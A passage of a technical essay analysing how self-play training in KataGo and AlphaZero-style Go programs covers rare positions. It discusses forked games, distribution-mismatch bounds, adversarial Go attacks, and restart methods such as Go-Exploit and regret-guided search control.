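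which is 1 in 4 for two moves, 1 in 64 for four and 1 in 256 for five. That few branches run deep is again an inference from the stated rule, not a count from the training data. If games averaged 200 moves, the main run would have started about 21 million branches. Around 80,000 would have reached five moves, and fewer than one would be expected to reach 14.

A branch can start from any position in the game, so one or two branch moves may be enough to reach a strange position near ordinary play. But branches will hardly ever reach a position that takes an opponent a long series of moves KataGo rates as pointless.

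### Forked games

In 5 per cent of games, KataGo plays one unusual move early on. It first waits a random number of turns, with a mean of 0.025 times the number of points on the board, or about 9 turns on a 19×19 board. It then picks between 3 and 10 legal moves uniformly at random, evaluates each resulting position once with the network, and plays the best of them. Finally, it adjusts the komi to make the game even and continues as normal.

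This choice does not depend on the policy prior or the search. If there are around 350 legal moves and each number of candidates from 3 to 10 is equally likely, about 83 per cent of forks would play a move outside the network's ten highest-rated. Forking therefore pushes games away from ordinary openings much more strongly than noise does.

The value estimate still limits which moves forks play. A fork can choose from the lower-rated half of the moves only if all the candidates come from that half, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time. Taking the best candidate avoids wasting games on hopeless moves, but it also makes forks less useful for finding moves that the network undervalues.

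Forked games have a big advantage over side positions because they have real results. Every recorded position in a forked game gets the actual winner, final score and ownership as its targets. If the fork leads to a group that the network predicts will survive and a player captures it, the data will include the capture.

Adjusting komi to make the game even also helps, because the outcome then depends on how well each side handles the strange position. Without the adjustment, one wasted move could leave a player so far behind that they would lose nearly every such game.

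At a forking rate of 5 per cent, the main run would have included around 210,000 forked games across all board sizes. But each contains only one forced departure from the usual move choice, nearly always early in the game. On the full board, fewer than 4 per cent of forks would happen after turn 30. After the fork, both sides choose moves in the usual way, so an unusual opening can develop into a fairly ordinary middle game.

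### Games that look decided

KataGo never resigns in self-play and plays every game to the end, which gives it a final score and the owner of every point. To save time, it searches less once it has estimated the losing side's chance of winning at below 5 per cent for five turns in a row.

Let $p$ be that chance and $\lambda = p/0.05$. The limit on visits falls from the full-search limit $N$ towards the fast-search limit $n$, and the program records positions with a lower probability:

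$$\text{visit limit} = \lambda N + (1-\lambda)n, \qquad \text{chance of recording} = 0.1 + 0.9\lambda$$

(The paper prints $n$ and $N$ the other way round. That would make searches longer as the game became more one-sided, which contradicts the stated aim of finishing faster.)

| Losing side's chance | Visit limit with $N=1000$, $n=200$ | Chance of recording |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2.5% | 600 | 55% |
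| 1% | 360 | 28% |
| 0 | 200 | 10% |

For most games this is sensible. A network learns little from yet another position in which one side is 60 points ahead, and Wu points out that playing on gives cleaner and less biased targets than resigning. Resignation would record the wrong winner in games where the losing side would have come back to win.

But $p$ is an estimate. Suppose the search gives a player a 99 per cent chance of winning because it has missed that a large group can be captured. KataGo then searches the position with about a third of the usual visits and records it 28 per cent of the time. These reductions are largest where the program is most confident, whether or not its estimate is correct. Wu doesn't measure how often the program is confident and wrong. Such errors could matter a good deal for a blind spot, because an opponent would want to exploit them.

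### What the 2019 experiments tested

Wu tested several parts of KataGo by removing them and training for about two days. He compared the resulting networks after equal amounts of self-play computation.

The main run reached a rating of 1329 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Without forced playouts and pruning, the rating was 1276. The gap of 53 points corresponds to an expected score of about 58 per cent for the stronger player, and Wu estimates that the run without the two techniques needed 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. Without playout cap randomization, the rating was 1242, and he estimates that the run needed 1.37 times as much training. Randomizing the cap also beat every fixed limit he tried, from 100 to 600 visits.

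These simple changes produced useful gains. Forced playouts and pruning made little difference early in training and more later, so Wu suspects their advantage would have kept growing beyond two days. But the experiment removed both together, so it can't separate the benefit of searching noisy moves longer from the benefit of cleaner policy targets.

The ratings also come from ordinary matches between KataGo networks. They played on the full board with a komi of 7.5 and 1,600 visits per move, and a low temperature added some variety to the first 20 turns. A network could gain 53 points in such games without improving in positions that neither side tends to enter.

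Wu writes that the randomized openings, side positions and forked games supply the small amount of randomness that training needs, but otherwise very likely have only a limited effect on learning speed and strength. That is a reasonable expectation for match play, but the paper has no ablation to test it, and no run tests whether these settings improve play in unusual positions. Trudeau and Bowling later compared KataGo's approach with restarts from stored positions.

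KataGo's test for promoting new networks also doesn't directly reward a network for learning to handle forked openings. During the 200 test games, the program turns off handicaps, branching, noise and forced playouts, fixes the komi at 7.5, and searches every move from the first turn. These settings make the comparison less noisy.

Methods that improve match play do not always help training, either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) notes that in matches KataGo can choose moves by a lower confidence bound, which favours a move whose value the search has established more firmly. This makes it stronger, but KataGo's creator found that using it in self-play slowed training, so self-play leaves it out.

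### Changes after the 2019 run

Wu's percentages describe one run, and later networks trained under somewhat different settings. For example, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that 53.6 per cent of games in recent KataGo training were on the full board, up from the 50 per cent that Wu reached in 2019.

The March 2020 notes in KataGo's *Releases* list a new option to start a larger share of self-play games from a fair position. The mid-2020 notes include a fix for a very rare bug in how games were forked and initialized, which could make the program wrong about which moves were legal under territory scoring. By then, some experimental networks had also trained on hint positions, which come with a suggested move for the search to examine.

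According to KataGo's *Distributed Training* notes, a later release addressed an issue that the developers believed was limiting the diversity of self-play games. The release drew one komi for setting up the board and a separate one for playing the game. The notes don't explain why this helps, but the likely reason is that the network's preferred opening depends on the komi, so changing the komi makes it continue from openings it might not have chosen. The developers expected better long-term learning, particularly on small boards, but gave no measurements. A subsequent version, described in KataGo's *Releases*, made the choice of komi at the start more flexible again.

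The March 2020 release also added an option to give more weight in training to positions with surprising evaluations. This could partly offset the thinning of training data from games that look decided, since a sudden reversal is a surprise. However, the option only affects positions that self-play has reached, and if neither side finds the move that would overturn the evaluation, there may be no surprise to record.

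## Calculations of how far noise can carry a game

Suppose that an opponent can exploit a program's blind spot, a kind of position that the program consistently misjudges, only after making twenty particular moves. For the position to enter the training data, self-play would have to produce the same twenty moves by chance. If the program plays each one with a probability of 5 per cent, and the choices are independent, the chance of all twenty in one game is

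$$0.05^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-27}$$

or about once in $10^{26}$ games. At the pace of KataGo's 2019 run, 4.2 million games in 19 days, the expected wait would be more than $10^{18}$ years.

For many unusual moves, 5 per cent is too high. In the AlphaZero example, the program played a particular noisy move only 0.25 per cent of the time when it looked 0.2 worse, and KataGo turns its noise off on about three turns in four. But the calculation also assumes that each move has a fixed turn and that the moves are unrelated, and both assumptions can make the result far too small.

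### Different move orders

Players can often reach the same arrangement of stones in many different orders. Suppose one player has 100 turns in a game and, on each turn, a chance $q$ of making a move that helps to build the position. The chance of at least $k$ helpful moves is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{100} \binom{100}{j} q^j (1-q)^{100-j}$$

The table multiplies this by 4.2 million to give the expected number of such games in a run the size of KataGo's.

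| Chance of a helpful move per turn | 5 moves needed | 10 moves needed | 20 moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 million | 120,000 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 14,000 | 0.3 | $10^{-13}$ |
| 0.5% | 670 | 0.0005 | $10^{-19}$ |

When $q$ is 5 per cent, letting the twenty moves come on any turn raises the chance by a factor of about $10^{19}$, enough to give the run a fair chance of producing one such game. But $q$ is that high only if every unusual move helps, and most places on the board are wrong for any particular plan. If the program makes an unusual move on 5 per cent of turns and one in ten of them helps, $q$ is 0.5 per cent. The chance of twenty helpful moves is then about $3 \times 10^{-26}$, close to the original figure.

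The model is very simple, so the steep drop along each row matters more than any single entry. At 0.5 per cent, going from five moves to ten makes the position more than a million times rarer. Random variation can therefore cover positions a few moves from typical play quite well and still miss those ten moves away.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how unevenly self-play covers a game. They identified positions by the pieces on the board, so different move orders leading to the same position counted together. In Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game, the frequency of a position roughly followed Zipf's law, meaning it was inversely proportional to the position's rank. The thousandth most common position occurred about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Random play gave a similar curve, which suggests that much of the unevenness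 comes from the branching of the game. Preferences for particular moves add to the unevenness. When Neumann and Gros set the move temperature below 0.05 in Connect Four, a small set of repeated games accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of the positions visited.

### Moves that depend on each other

An unusual move can make the next one more likely. Suppose the first five of the twenty moves have a 5 per cent chance each, but the shape they create makes the other fifteen natural, with a 50 per cent chance each. The probability is now

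$$0.05^5 \times 0.5^{15} \approx 10^{-11}$$

which is $10^{15}$ times higher than before, even with every move on a fixed turn. If ordinary play completes a strange shape once it has begun, noise only has to supply the beginning.

Learning can help even more, because the results of one game change how the program plays later ones. A program that plays a move 5 per cent of the time will try it about once in 20 games. If the move improves its results, training raises the move's prior, and the program can build on it. Finding twenty such moves one after another would take about 20 × 20 = 400 games, while finding them all in a single game would take about $10^{26}$ attempts. This is why self-play can discover long corner sequences that random moves would almost never produce.

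The shortcut only works if each step improves the chance of winning even without the later ones. If a plan needs all twenty moves, a game with only nineteen of them still ends in a loss, and training then makes those nineteen moves less likely.

Most random departures in Go also have no later moves to support them. A stray stone inside the opponent's area may become useless after a single reply, or without one, in which case the player who placed it has lost a turn. The next random departure will probably be unrelated to the first.

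Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that shows how much direction matters. An agent starts at the left end of a row of $n$ positions and has to reach the right end. Of its three possible actions, two lead one step left and one leads one step right. If it chooses at random, it needs three tries on average to move right from the first position. Each later step takes three tries plus twice the time of the step before, because after every slip the agent has to regain lost ground. The steps therefore take 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, which add up to

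$$3(2^n - n - 1)$$

For 50 positions this is around $10^{15}$ actions, while an agent that always goes right needs 49. The analogy with Go isn't exact, since a wasted stone usually stays on the board. Go is harder in one respect, because a self-play game that fails to reach the position ends, and the next usually starts from the beginning.

### An opponent with a plan

An opponent aiming for a particular position can play a long series of moves that look bad. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game between an adversary, a program trained to beat one fixed opponent, and that opponent, called the victim. The adversary made many seemingly poor moves, and by move 24 the victim estimated its own chance of winning at 98 per cent. For more than 100 moves, little looked suspicious. The adversary then invaded the victim's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, with stones that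 the victim could eventually have captured. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player describes the same pattern, in which the adversary spends a long time in a theoretically lost position and the victim never detects any danger.

In self-play, no player would have a reason to continue this way. If a self-play game did follow the same course, KataGo would treat the game as decided. With the losing side's chance of winning at 2 per cent, KataGo would roughly halve the search limit and record fewer than half of the positions.

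The advantage of planning can be put as a ratio. Suppose the opponent always makes the twenty planned moves, and the program chooses its replies just as it does in self-play. The probabilities of the replies are then the same in both cases and cancel out. For this exact sequence,

$$\frac{\text{probability against the opponent}}{\text{probability in self-play}} = \left(\frac{1}{0.05}\right)^{20} \approx 10^{26}$$

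### The mismatch bound

The same kind of ratio limits how much a low average error in training can guarantee. Let $e(s)$ be the program's error on position $s$, which is never negative. Let $d(s)$ be the training distribution and $d'(s)$ the distribution of positions against a particular opponent. The average error against that opponent satisfies

$$\sum_s d'(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)}\,d(s)\,e(s) \le \left(\max_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)}\right) \sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

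The final sum is the average training error. The inequality holds because replacing every ratio with the largest one cannot lower the total. If the opponent can reach a position that never occurs in training, the largest ratio is infinite, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error against that opponent.

This step is part of a proof by Kakade and Langford in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the largest ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient. Kakade and Langford's own theorem compares a learned policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

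$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(s)}$$

The left side is the reward that the learned policy gives up when games start from the distribution $D$, which can differ from the training start distribution $\mu$. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the average gain that better actions could bring at the positions visited in training, and the discount $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, about the number of moves in a game of Go. The theorem uses the best policy's positions in the numerator of the ratio. Replacing them with an opponent's positions is an adaptation that relies only on the averaging step.

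The largest ratio is always at least 1, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes for learning from a fixed set of data. A value near 1 means that the training data closely match the play that matters. Spreading the data evenly over all positions keeps the ratio finite, but *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the number of positions as its upper limit. For Go that is about $10^{170}$, too large to be a useful guarantee.

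Kakade and Langford recommend restarts from a more uniform set of positions, because the starting positions put a floor under the training distribution:

$$d_{\pi,\mu}(s) \ge (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$, a position that starts one game in 1,000 makes up at least five millionths of the discounted training distribution, even if the program's own moves always avoid it. This minimum holds in Go because games end. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that it disappears in tasks that run indefinitely and count only the long-run average reward, because the starting position no longer affects the result.

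There is some evidence that more even coverage helps. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment in which a chess network trained on human games did better on puzzles when training sampled positions uniformly rather than by how often people reached them.

### Why covering good play is not enough

Two-player games need wider coverage than tasks with a single learner. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that data on the best play by both sides is not enough when a program learns from fixed data. In their example, each player makes one move, and the first player wants a high number while the second wants a low one.

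| | Second player chooses $b_1$ | Second player chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player chooses $a_2$ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data include every combination except $a_2$ against $b_1$. If the missing payoff is 0, best play is $a_1$ against $b_1$. If it is 1, best play is $a_2$ against $b_2$. The data include best play in both cases, but no amount of data on these three combinations can show which case is true. A player who settles on $a_2$ gives up 0.25 if the payoff is 0, and one who settles on $a_1$ gives up 0.5 if it is 1.

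Cui and Du show that the data must cover each side's best strategy against every strategy the other side could use, including bad ones. This also holds when the players take turns. Self-play data covers much less, mostly good moves against good replies.

The proof treats every combination of moves as a separate entry in a table and allows no new games. But a Go program keeps generating games, and its network can estimate a missing entry from similar ones. The theorem shows that good play on both sides does not determine the right answer to unusual play, but it cannot show how often a network will guess that answer correctly.

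### A region with one millionth of the data

Suppose that a group of related positions makes up one millionth of the training data and the program misjudges all of them. It also misjudges 1 per cent of all other positions. Its average error is

$$0.999999 \times 0.01 + 0.000001 \times 1 = 0.01000099$$

If the program learned to judge the whole region correctly, its average error would fall from 1.0001 to 1.0000 per cent. But the program is wrong every time against an opponent that always steers into the region. If the opponent spreads its games over the region in the same proportions as the training data, the ratio is one million. The bound would then guarantee an error below 1 per cent against this opponent only if the average training error were below $10^{-8}$.

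If the region made up one millionth of KataGo's 241 million training samples, it would supply 241 of them. Wu trained on a moving window of recent samples, which held about 22 million by the end of the run, so about 22 of those would come from the region. All 22 could come from a single game and share one result. Each training step used 256 samples, so about one step in 3,900 would include a position from the region.

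Ordinary matches would hardly reveal the problem either. If one game in 100,000 entered the region, the roughly 147,000 games that Wu used to rate his shorter training runs would include one or two such games. Even if the program lost them, its rating would barely change.

Kakade and Langford make the same point about training in general. The usual measure of performance gives almost no weight to improvement in unlikely positions, even when the program needs that improvement to play close to optimally.

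### Reaching every position eventually

If every legal move always has some chance of being chosen, a program that plays forever could be expected to reach every position. This is true if the chance of reaching the position in a game never falls below some fixed positive number $p$. The expected wait is then at most $1/p$ games, and the chance of at least one visit in $N$ games is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

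For $p = 10^{-9}$ and KataGo's 4.2 million games, that minimum is only 0.4 per cent. Kakade and Langford are interested in what a method can find in a reasonable time, so they set aside what it learns in the limit.

Reaching a new kind of position in one game would rarely be enough for the network to learn it. KataGo's final training window of 22 million samples corresponds to fewer than 400,000 games. If the network needed 1,000 recent games to learn a new kind of position (an invented number), about one game in 400 would have to include it. A single such game early in the run would have left the window long before the end.

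The chance $p$ can also shrink during training. Suppose each new network is half as likely as the last to enter a position, and each plays the same number of games. The expected number of visits over unlimited training is then only twice the number expected from the first network, so the program might never reach the position.

Kakade and Langford show a similar effect with two states and a method that adjusts the policy directly. As the program learns in one state, it visits the other less often, which slows learning there. The second state's share of visits falls from 0.2 to as low as $10^{-7}$, and performance plateaus for a long time. AlphaZero's search and noise work differently, so this example does not predict how fast the effect would appear in Go. It does show that a method with a guarantee for infinite training can still make almost no progress over any practical period.

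### The objection from generalization

The calculation for twenty moves has a serious weakness, because it would condemn ordinary positions too. Suppose a normal game lasts 200 moves and the program gives each move it plays a probability of one half. The chance of that exact game is

$$0.5^{200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

which makes it some $10^{34}$ times less likely than the sequence of twenty unusual moves. Yet the program handles most of the new positions in its games very well, so rarity alone clearly does not produce a blind spot.

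A network can learn from common groups that two eyes make a group safe, then apply the rule to a group it has never seen. How often the exact position came up in training hardly matters if the same rule gives the right answer in millions of others.

Measurements of self-play support the objection. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate a position's regret as the average squared difference between the search's value estimates and the game's result, from that position to the end of the game. Most positions have a regret near zero, and high values are rare. However, if both sides evaluate a doomed group as safe and neither attacks it, the result can match the mistaken estimate, and the regret stays low.

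Neumann and Gros avoided this problem in Connect Four by comparing the network with perfect play. They used a solver to find the true value of each position, and found that the network's error tended to increase as positions became rarer. The solver took exponentially less time on the rarer positions, so difficulty of search does not explain the network's larger errors on them.

The evidence is limited because positions that are easy for a solver may still be hard for a network, and rare positions in Connect Four tend to come later in the game. Neumann and Gros also found that the error rose smoothly, with no sudden jump between positions the network had learned and those it had not. They suggest this is because board positions are not independent tasks. That fits the objection well, since experience with common positions seems to help with rarer ones, but not enough to make up the whole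 difference.

So for a blind spot to form, positions must be rare, and the rule that the network learned from common positions must also give the wrong answer in them. KataGo's creator has proposed an explanation of this kind for the cyclic attack, in which a method of counting liberties that works for most groups fails when a group closes into a ring. Rarity matters because the network could correct the error only by learning an exception or a more general rule. In the example with one millionth of the data, training would give it almost no reward for doing so.

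The number of moves between a position and the training data can be a misleading measure of distance. A position only two moves from a common shape can be a blind spot if those moves change which rule applies, even if the network has no trouble with a position hundreds of moves from anything it trained on. Extra training examples should therefore help most when they lead the network to a better general rule. If it learns only to recognize the shapes in those examples, an opponent may still exploit the same faulty rule with a different shape.

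## Controlled training experiments with stored starting positions

Restarting games from stored positions keeps those positions in the training data even if the program's own moves always avoid them. But someone has to choose the positions, and nobody has a list of the ones a Go program misjudges.

Go-Exploit, by Trudeau and Bowling, keeps an archive of positions from the program's own earlier play. Each new game starts from the initial position with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise from a position drawn uniformly at random from the archive. Both sides then play to the end as usual, and the network trains on the new game and its result.

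### What a restart changes

Trudeau and Bowling tried four archives of two kinds. A visited archive collects the positions that games passed through and keeps either all of them or only the most recent. A search archive collects every unfinished position from the search trees and keeps either the most recent or a random sample of all of them.

Games started from archived search positions can supply results for positions that the search visited but the original game never reached. In the earlier example, roughly 3 per cent of the positions in the tree follow one of the twelve noisy moves. A game can restart from one of these positions at any stage, whereas AlphaZero almost never plays such moves after the opening.

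Restarting games from an archive of visited positions gives limited help with rare positions. If the program plays the same way after a restart as it does in a full game, restarted games reach each kind of position at move 50 in the same proportion as full games do, because a kind of position that is rare in games is also rare in the archive. Any one stored position will also probably never start a game. In 9 by 9 Go, the archive of recent positions held a million entries and each game added about 28, so an entry lasted for about 36,000 games. Since 90 per cent of games started from an entry drawn from the archive, an entry had about a 3 per cent chance of starting a game before it was replaced.

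Visited archives change the data by adding positions from late in the game and by changing where random moves occur. Go-Exploit samples the first $k$ moves after a game's starting position, which may be deep in the middle game. For three of the four archives in 9 by 9 Go, the best setting was a single sampled move. Positions from restarted games also enter a visited archive, so a later restart can add another random move to the same line of play. Random moves do not accumulate this way in the search archives, because separate processes fill those archives and always play from the initial position.

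### Go-Exploit against AlphaZero

Trudeau and Bowling trained each program for 600 learning steps in Connect Four and 900 in 9 by 9 Go, with 4,096 new positions per step. They tuned AlphaZero and each version of Go-Exploit separately, then ran every program 30 times with its best settings. In Go, all four archives worked best with $\lambda$ = 0.1, which meant that nine games in ten began from a stored position. In Connect Four, one version did best when none of its training games began from the initial position.

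During training, the programs played against MCTS-Solver, a tree-search program without a neural network, which used up to 1,000 times as many passes per move as they did. The main measure was the average win rate over the whole run, which depends on learning speed as well as final strength. Go-Exploit beat AlphaZero on this measure in both games, by a much larger margin in Go. However, AlphaZero eventually reached a similar win rate in Go, and with different settings it could also catch up in Connect Four, though more slowly.

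The saved networks also played each other. The table gives Go-Exploit's score against AlphaZero, with 1,800 games behind each figure.

| Archive | Connect Four, step 300 | Connect Four, step 600 | 9×9 Go, step 300 | 9×9 Go, step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited, all positions | 53.8% | 64.3% | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Visited, most recent | 48.3% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Search, random sample | 51.3% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
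| Search, most recent | 58.2% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 65.2% |

These results, from 30 runs per program, are strong evidence that restarts speed up learning in small games. The choice of archive matters less. By the end of training in Go, the four versions were within a few percentage points of each other.

It is less clear why restarts help. Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, especially late in the game, though fewer near the start. Its games were also shorter. In 9 by 9 Go, AlphaZero finished about 75 games per learning step, or 55 moves per game, while every version of Go-Exploit finished more than 147, or about 28 moves per game. Go-Exploit therefore got about twice as many game results from the same number of positions. Value training has few results to learn from, so this alone could explain much of the gain, even if the positions were no more varied. Trudeau and Bowling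 suggest both the varied positions and the extra results as explanations, and also that restarts let the program play with less randomness. Their experiments do not separate the three.

They also measured the accuracy of the value estimates directly, by having each finished program play games from the initial position and comparing its estimates with the results. In 9 by 9 Go, the average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit's lower error is surprising, since AlphaZero had trained only on games from that starting position. But the results came from each program's own games, so a mistake that both sides share would not count as an error.

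Trudeau and Bowling also tested AlphaZero with KataGo's way of choosing starting positions, which uses openings from the policy prior, branches and forked games. In Connect Four, the tuned version did slightly better than plain AlphaZero but much worse than Go-Exploit with a search archive. Adding KataGo's branches to Go-Exploit made little difference. Go-Exploit did benefit from two other KataGo methods, mixing fast and full searches and forcing extra visits to noisy moves.

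This experiment compared starting rules in Connect Four, a game of about 28 moves, and did not use KataGo itself. Win rates in Connect Four also do not measure how well KataGo's starting rules prepare it for odd amateur games, which was part of their purpose. A forked game can begin with a move the search would never visit, so KataGo's rules reach some positions that a Go-Exploit archive would lack.

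### Choosing starting positions by regret

Most positions in a uniform archive are ones the program already handles well, and the share grows as it improves. Tsai and colleagues therefore restart from positions with high regret. Their method, Regret-Guided Search Control, calculates it for position $s_t$ in a game that ends at $s_T$ with result $z$ as

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i) - z\big)^2$$

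where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at position $s_i$.

Suppose that White loses a game, so that $z = -1$ from White's side. The table follows the last five moves, with invented estimates. (It leaves out the final position, where nobody has a move to choose.)

| Position | White's estimated value | Squared difference from −1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
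| 2 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 0.94 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The regret for position 2 is (3.24 + 2.56 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4, or 1.52. This is the highest value in the table, and position 2 is where the estimate first goes badly wrong. Restarting a game there lets both players replay the part they misjudged.

A position can have high regret even when the estimate was right. White may have been winning at position 2 and then lost through a random move. A perfectly balanced position also has a squared difference of 1 whoever wins. Replaying the position helps distinguish these cases from wrong estimates, because an accurate estimate should agree with the results more often.

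Positions that occurred only in a search tree have no result, so the program has to predict their regret. Tsai and colleagues found this difficult, because high values are rare and fall quickly once the program trains on them. They added a ranking network that only has to put the worst positions first. It gives each position a score $g_s$, which the program converts into a probability $\rho(s)$, and training minimizes

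$$-\log \sum_s \rho(s)\,e^{R(s)}, \qquad \rho(s) = \frac{e^{g_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{g_{s'}}}$$

If three positions have regrets of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5 and the network scores them equally, each has a probability of one third and the loss is −0.80. If the network raises the third position's probability to 0.8, the loss falls to −1.34. The network can therefore reach a low loss by scoring the third position highest, without predicting its regret of 1.5. In tests on positions with known results, the ranking network found positions with higher regret than a network that predicted the values directly. Programs that used it also played better in all three games Tsai and colleagues tried.

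The stored positions go into a small buffer, which works as follows.

1. After a game, the ranking network scores every position from the game and its search trees, and the program picks the one with the highest score.
2. If the position occurred in the game, the program calculates its regret from the result. Otherwise, a second network estimates it.
3. The position enters the buffer if there is room, or if its regret exceeds the lowest one there. The standard buffer holds 100 positions.
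4. Half of all games start from the buffer, and the chance of choosing a position is proportional to its regret to the power of ten.
5. After the new game, the program replaces the old regret with the average of the old and new values.

Raising regret to the tenth power concentrates the games on the positions with the highest regret. A position with a regret of 1.2 is six times as likely to start a game as one with a regret of 1.0. If the next game from the 1.2 position gives a regret of 0.2, its stored value drops to 0.7, and it becomes about 220 times less likely to start a game, relative to the others. A position in this buffer can start many games until the program predicts the result well, while a position in Go-Exploit's archive will probably never start one.

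### Results of Regret-Guided Search Control

Tsai and colleagues compared their method with AlphaZero and with the version of Go-Exploit that keeps recently visited positions. They used 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained a small network with each method, using the same number of positions. The Elo ratings came from games between the final networks and an AlphaZero network from halfway through training. The final networks also played several established programs, which for Go were small KataGo networks.

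| Game | Elo gain over AlphaZero | Elo gain over Go-Exploit | AlphaZero's wins against other programs | Go-Exploit's wins | Regret-guided wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 | 45.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 | 51.7% | 52.9% | 57.8% |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The regret-guided program was on average 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit, which correspond to expected scores of about 61 and 63 per cent. It came first in every comparison, though some of its leads over Go-Exploit are within the margins of error.

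It is less clear whether AlphaZero or Go-Exploit is stronger. Go-Exploit finished 20 Elo points behind AlphaZero in Go and 38 behind in Hex. But it won more often than AlphaZero did against KataGo and against MoHex, a strong Hex program. So even in ordinary matches, the choice of opponent can change which training method looks better.

Go-Exploit led early in training but lost its advantage later. Tsai and colleagues suggest that randomly drawn positions are often useful while the network still has a lot to learn, but are mostly familiar once it is strong. Trudeau and Bowling's results in Go fit this explanation, with Go-Exploit's score falling from around 79 per cent to around 65 per cent, but in Connect Four its score rose over the same run.

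A second experiment started from a program that was already strong. Tsai and colleagues took a larger network that had been trained with AlphaZero for about 1,060 GPU-hours on 9 by 9 Go, and continued training it with each method for about 100 more. Each resulting network played 1,200 games against a KataGo network with the same number of layers.

| Program | Wins against KataGo |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.3% ± 2.6% |
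| AlphaZero | 70.2% ± 2.7% |
| Go-Exploit | 69.2% ± 2.7% |
| Regret-Guided Search Control | 78.2% ± 2.5% |

This experiment is the better test of whether restarts can find the mistakes that ordinary self-play leaves behind. Two methods made no measurable progress with the extra training, while the regret-guided method gained nine percentage points. The extra networks added only about 3 per cent to the time per iteration here. In the first experiment, they made each iteration of Go training take about 25 per cent longer, so the gains of 77 and 89 Elo are for equal numbers of positions, not equal time. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, so their margins are a poor guide to how much a third run might differ.

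They also report that regret fell while positions were in the buffer, on average from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go. Some of that fall would happen without any learning, because a position enters the buffer after one unusually surprising game, and the next game from it will usually be less surprising.

A position from 9 by 9 Go gives more direct evidence. White could win only by forming a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first there loses their stones. After the program had restarted from this position in training, its win rate there against an AlphaZero opponent rose from 47 per cent to over 90. In another position with the same structure, it rose from 47 to 85 per cent, so the network seems to have learned something that applies beyond a single position. But the program was already winning about half its games from the first position before this training, so some self-play games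 would have exposed the mistake.

Both teams measured strength and learning speed, but neither trained a new adversary against a finished program. A higher win rate against KataGo shows that the program makes fewer mistakes in those games. An adversary would search for the remaining mistakes and could exploit the same one repeatedly.

### Mistakes that both sides share

A visited archive can contain only positions that self-play has reached. A search archive extends only slightly further, because the search rarely visits moves that the program underrates. If an opponent needs to play twenty moves that the program considers pointless, the position after the tenth will almost certainly be in neither kind of archive. Kakade and Langford's minimum share of training applies only to positions that can start a game, so it is zero for a position missing from the archive. This is inferred from how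 the archives fill up; neither team measured it.

Regret also stays low when neither side exposes a mistake, and an example shows by how much. Suppose that Black could capture a large white group but never attacks it, because the network evaluates it as safe. White's estimates over the last four moves might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, with a result of 1:

$$R = \frac{0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0001}{4} \approx 0.013$$

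Black would have won with correct play, so the first estimate was wrong by 1.8, a squared error of 3.24. The calculated regret is about 250 times smaller, so the position looks like one the program has mastered and has almost no chance of entering the buffer.

A more varied search does not necessarily help. If the search never finds the capture, the regret of the positions in its tree has to be estimated by the second network, which was trained on games in which such groups survived. Noise might still make Black start the attack by accident. If Black then follows it through, White's defeat produces a very high regret, and the program will replay the position many times. Regret-guided restarts still depend on such an accident, but they could turn a single one into a lot of training, which uniform restarts would rarely do.

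Tsai and colleagues also tested regret-based restarts on a toy problem, a branching tree in which only one path guarantees a reward. Restarting in proportion to regret led to better rewards than restarting at random or not at all. But the tree has no opponent, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method helps with mistakes that go unnoticed in self-play because both players make them.

A recent chess program selects its restarts by different rules that have a similar weakness. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a system that trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs and played 3.25 million games. About half of them began with random legal moves, and the other half came from an archive of self-play positions. A position can enter the archive only if

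- the original game lasted at least 15 more moves, counting each player's moves separately;
- the search's value estimate was between −0.8 and 0.8;
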